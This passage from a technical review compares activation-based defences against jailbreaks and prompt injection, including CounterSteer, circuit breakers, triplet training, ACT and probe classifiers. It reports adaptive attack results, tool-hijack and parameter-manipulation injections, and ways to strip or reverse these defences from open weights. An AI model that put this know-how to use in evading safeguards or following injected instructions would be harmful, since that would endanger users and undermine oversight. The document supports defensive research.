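### One attempt and many attempts

Russinovich then tested two kinds of attack on gpt-oss-20b, letting an attacker try 24 wordings on each of 18 cases. In a tool hijack, the hidden text makes the model use a tool the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, the model takes the action the user wanted but with a detail supplied by the attacker, such as the wrong account number for a payment.

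| Attack | Success per attempt | Cases with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter manipulation, undefended | 0.708 | 18 of 18 |
| Parameter manipulation, CounterSteer | 0.303 | 13 of 18 |
| Tool hijack, CounterSteer | 0.007 | 3 of 18 |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For tool hijacks, with $p = 0.007$ and $n = 24$, this gives 16%, or about 3 of the 18 cases, which matches the observed result. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore succeed in about one case in six, even though a single attempt rarely works.

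For parameter manipulation, the formula gives a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of the 24 attempts succeeds, so the defence should have failed in all 18 cases. But the vector blocked every wording in five of them. In the other 13, about 42% of attempts succeeded, so the attempts were evidently not independent. CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of a single attempt, but an attacker with 24 tries would still have succeeded in most cases.

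The attack wordings that worked best were bland corrections, whereas the training data had contrasted hidden instructions that differed in authority. The vector therefore missed a kind of attack that its contrast data didn't cover. Better data may not be enough to fix this, because Russinovich's probes could not detect from the model's activations that it would accept a manipulated detail until it was writing that detail. CounterSteer had acted long before then, and steering during the writing didn't help either.

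Other adaptive attacks did less damage. An attacker who had the exact vector and coefficient, and could compute gradients through the defended model, succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. In another test, an automated attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds. Its success rate on gpt-oss-20b was 17.5% with CounterSteer and 67.3% without it. Most of its successes came from its starting texts.

SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, let through only 1 of the 18 parameter cases. But Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign, a later version of the method, 96% of the time with a different search, so withstanding one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence will withstand another.

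### Circuit breakers

Fine-tuning can also use activations as its target, and the finished model then needs no vector at run time. The best-known example dates from 2024, when Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to lose their way whenever they began a harmful answer. For harmful text, the training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

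where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's activation and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the fine-tuned model's. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. A second term keeps activations on harmless conversations close to their old values. The idea is that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so it should be enough to disrupt the answer.

In the original tests on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. One attack manipulated the model's refusal direction, as in the studies described earlier, and its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. The model's refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

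The defence did much worse in later tests. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), automated conversations that escalated over as many as ten turns succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original model. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues had measured a false refusal rate of 6.2% on everyday conversations, but Chen and colleagues found a rate of 49.0% on OR-Bench's borderline requests.

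Other attacks change the numbers the model first computes for each input token, rather than the text itself. In the 2024 circuit breakers paper, these attacks had success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% on the two models tested. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) made three simple changes to the attack and reached 100% on both. The same attack also worked on three ordinary chat models, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers.

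### Training harmful activations to cluster

Circuit breakers push harmful activations away from their old positions but don't specify where they should go. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, added a destination. Their training uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

$$\max\big(0,\ d(h, p) - d(h, n) + m\big)$$

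For a harmful text, $h$ is the new activation, $p$ is the average of the new harmful activations, and $n$ is the old activation of the same text. The loss is zero once $h$ is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin $m$. If $h$ is 2 from $p$ and 5 from $n$, and the margin is 4, the loss is 1, so training continues to move $h$ towards $p$ and away from $n$. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful cluster. One version also trains a small attack module inside the model to generate difficult harmful examples.

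Against Llama-3-8B, the strongest text attack in the test succeeded on 52.5% of requests without a defence, 13.8% with circuit breakers and none with triplet training. The triplet result comes from 80 requests, so the true rate could be almost 4%. Like circuit breakers, triplet training adds no computation when the model runs, though training the version with the attack module takes up to 12 hours on one high-end processor. The model's score on MMLU hardly changed, but Simko and colleagues warn that the model may produce incoherent text if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

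Attacks on the input numbers were harder to score. With the attack module included in training, these attacks succeeded on 75.6% of requests according to one judge and 4.9% according to another. Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to the first judge's tendency to count an answer as harmful because of how it begins, even when the rest is nonsense. A defence that turns harmful answers into gibberish can therefore score very badly with one judge and very well with another.

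### Matching the disguised request to the plain one

Activation consistency training, or ACT, uses the fact that most models already refuse the plain version of a harmful request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fine-tuned five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each training pair contains a harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The training minimises

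$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{jailbreak})_{\ell,t} - h_{\text{old}}(\text{plain})_{\ell,t} \big\rVert^2$$

over all layers $\ell$ and the last few tokens $t$ that both prompts share. These are usually about six markers that end the user's turn and start the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues had restored refusals by steering at the same place, so it makes sense to train the model there. About 100 pairs were enough, along with 100 harmless prompts to limit side effects.

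Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 40 attempts worked, so the attack success rates account for an attacker who keeps trying.

| Model | Adaptive attack, undefended | Fixed jailbreaks, ACT | Adaptive attack, ACT | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 83.1% / 75.2% |
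| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80.3% / 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.4% | 14% | 60.9% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11.2% | 33% | 69.6% / 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1.0% | 0% | 75.9% / 70.1% |

These results are strong for so little training data. When Qwen3-8B was instead fine-tuned on the original model's answers to the same pairs, 30% of adaptive attacks succeeded, so part of the benefit comes from training on activations. However, the jailbreaks in ACT's training data came from PAIR, an automated rewording method, and the attacker also learned from PAIR-style examples. It may therefore have tried mostly the kinds of attack that ACT had learned to resist. ACT also lowers MMLU scores by up to eight points, more than most defences discussed here.

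ACT was much weaker against prompt injection. Adaptive attackers succeeded in 37% of test cases on gpt-oss-20b and at least 96% on Gemma.

### Probes that block or escalate

The best detectors often steer badly, but this doesn't matter for a probe because it only measures the activation. The software then uses that measurement to determine what to do.

Probes add almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

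Their system uses a linear probe to check every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuously as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model, also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether it is blocked. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually uses some extra computation instead of causing a refusal, so the threshold can be low. CAST, by contrast, steers towards refusal whenever its test is positive. The probe and the classifier also make fairly different mistakes, so the pair is more accurate than either alone.

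Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The extra computation was 3.5% of what the company's previous system needed.

People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to find a jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and none that worked on all eight. One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be 0.028 per thousand attempts, which would be worse than the 0.019 that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous system.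 Still, none of the steering defences above has faced nearly as much human effort. The system also has a narrower job than those defences, since it doesn't try to block every kind of harmful request.

Google DeepMind has said more about what it uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Like the method Anthropic describes, these probes read activations without changing them.

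The Google probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks. It missed 42.5% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, even though that model had no feedback from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed 20.7% but cost more than 10,000 times as much. Combining the two, with Flash classifying only the 8% of cases where the probe's score was inconclusive, gave a lower overall error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues say, however, that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

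The table compares the methods using the most demanding test of each that gives a clear figure.

| Method | What someone trains | Cost at run time | Effect on harmless use | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaks | A small steering network | Several small steps per steered activation | OR-Bench refusals: 1.7% to 20.7% (Mistral-7B) | Steering-aware suffixes: 15.5% |
| CounterSteer | A direction for each chosen layer | Negligible | 93–100% of task performance kept | Parameter manipulation: 13 of 18 cases |
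| Circuit breakers | The model's weights | None | OR-Bench refusals: 7.4% to 49.0% (Llama-3-8B) | Reinforcement-learning attacker: 100% |
| Triplet training | The model's weights | None | MMLU almost unchanged | Strongest text attack: 0 of 80 requests |
| ACT | The model's weights | None | MMLU down 3 to 8 points | Reinforcement-learning attacker: 0–33% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | A probe and a separate classifier | 3.5% of the previous system's | 0.05% of traffic flagged | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

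As in the earlier comparison of selective methods, the rows can't be ranked. For example, triplet training has a better figure than circuit breakers, but it was not tested against the attacker that broke circuit breakers.

### When the weights are public

Someone who wants harmful answers from a downloaded model can leave out a probe or separate classifier as easily as a control vector, because all three are additions to the software around the model.

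Protection built into the weights is harder to remove, but anyone who has the weights can still undo it. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between Qwen3-8B's activations before and after ACT to get a single direction. Subtracting that direction from the defended model's activations made it comply with most jailbreaks again, though the reversal was less complete in three of the other four models. Someone with the weights can also attack the model by changing its input numbers directly.

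If a model's weights are public, attackers can test attacks on their own copy, even when the company running the model keeps its vector secret. They may also be able to rebuild the vector. A vector rebuilt from the published CounterSteer recipe had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the real one. A company should therefore assume that attackers know its vector.

Prompt injection is the exception, because the attacker wants to harm the person running the model. That person has good reason to leave the vector in, so a defence like CounterSteer makes as much sense for a hobbyist's assistant on a home computer as for a company's hosted one.
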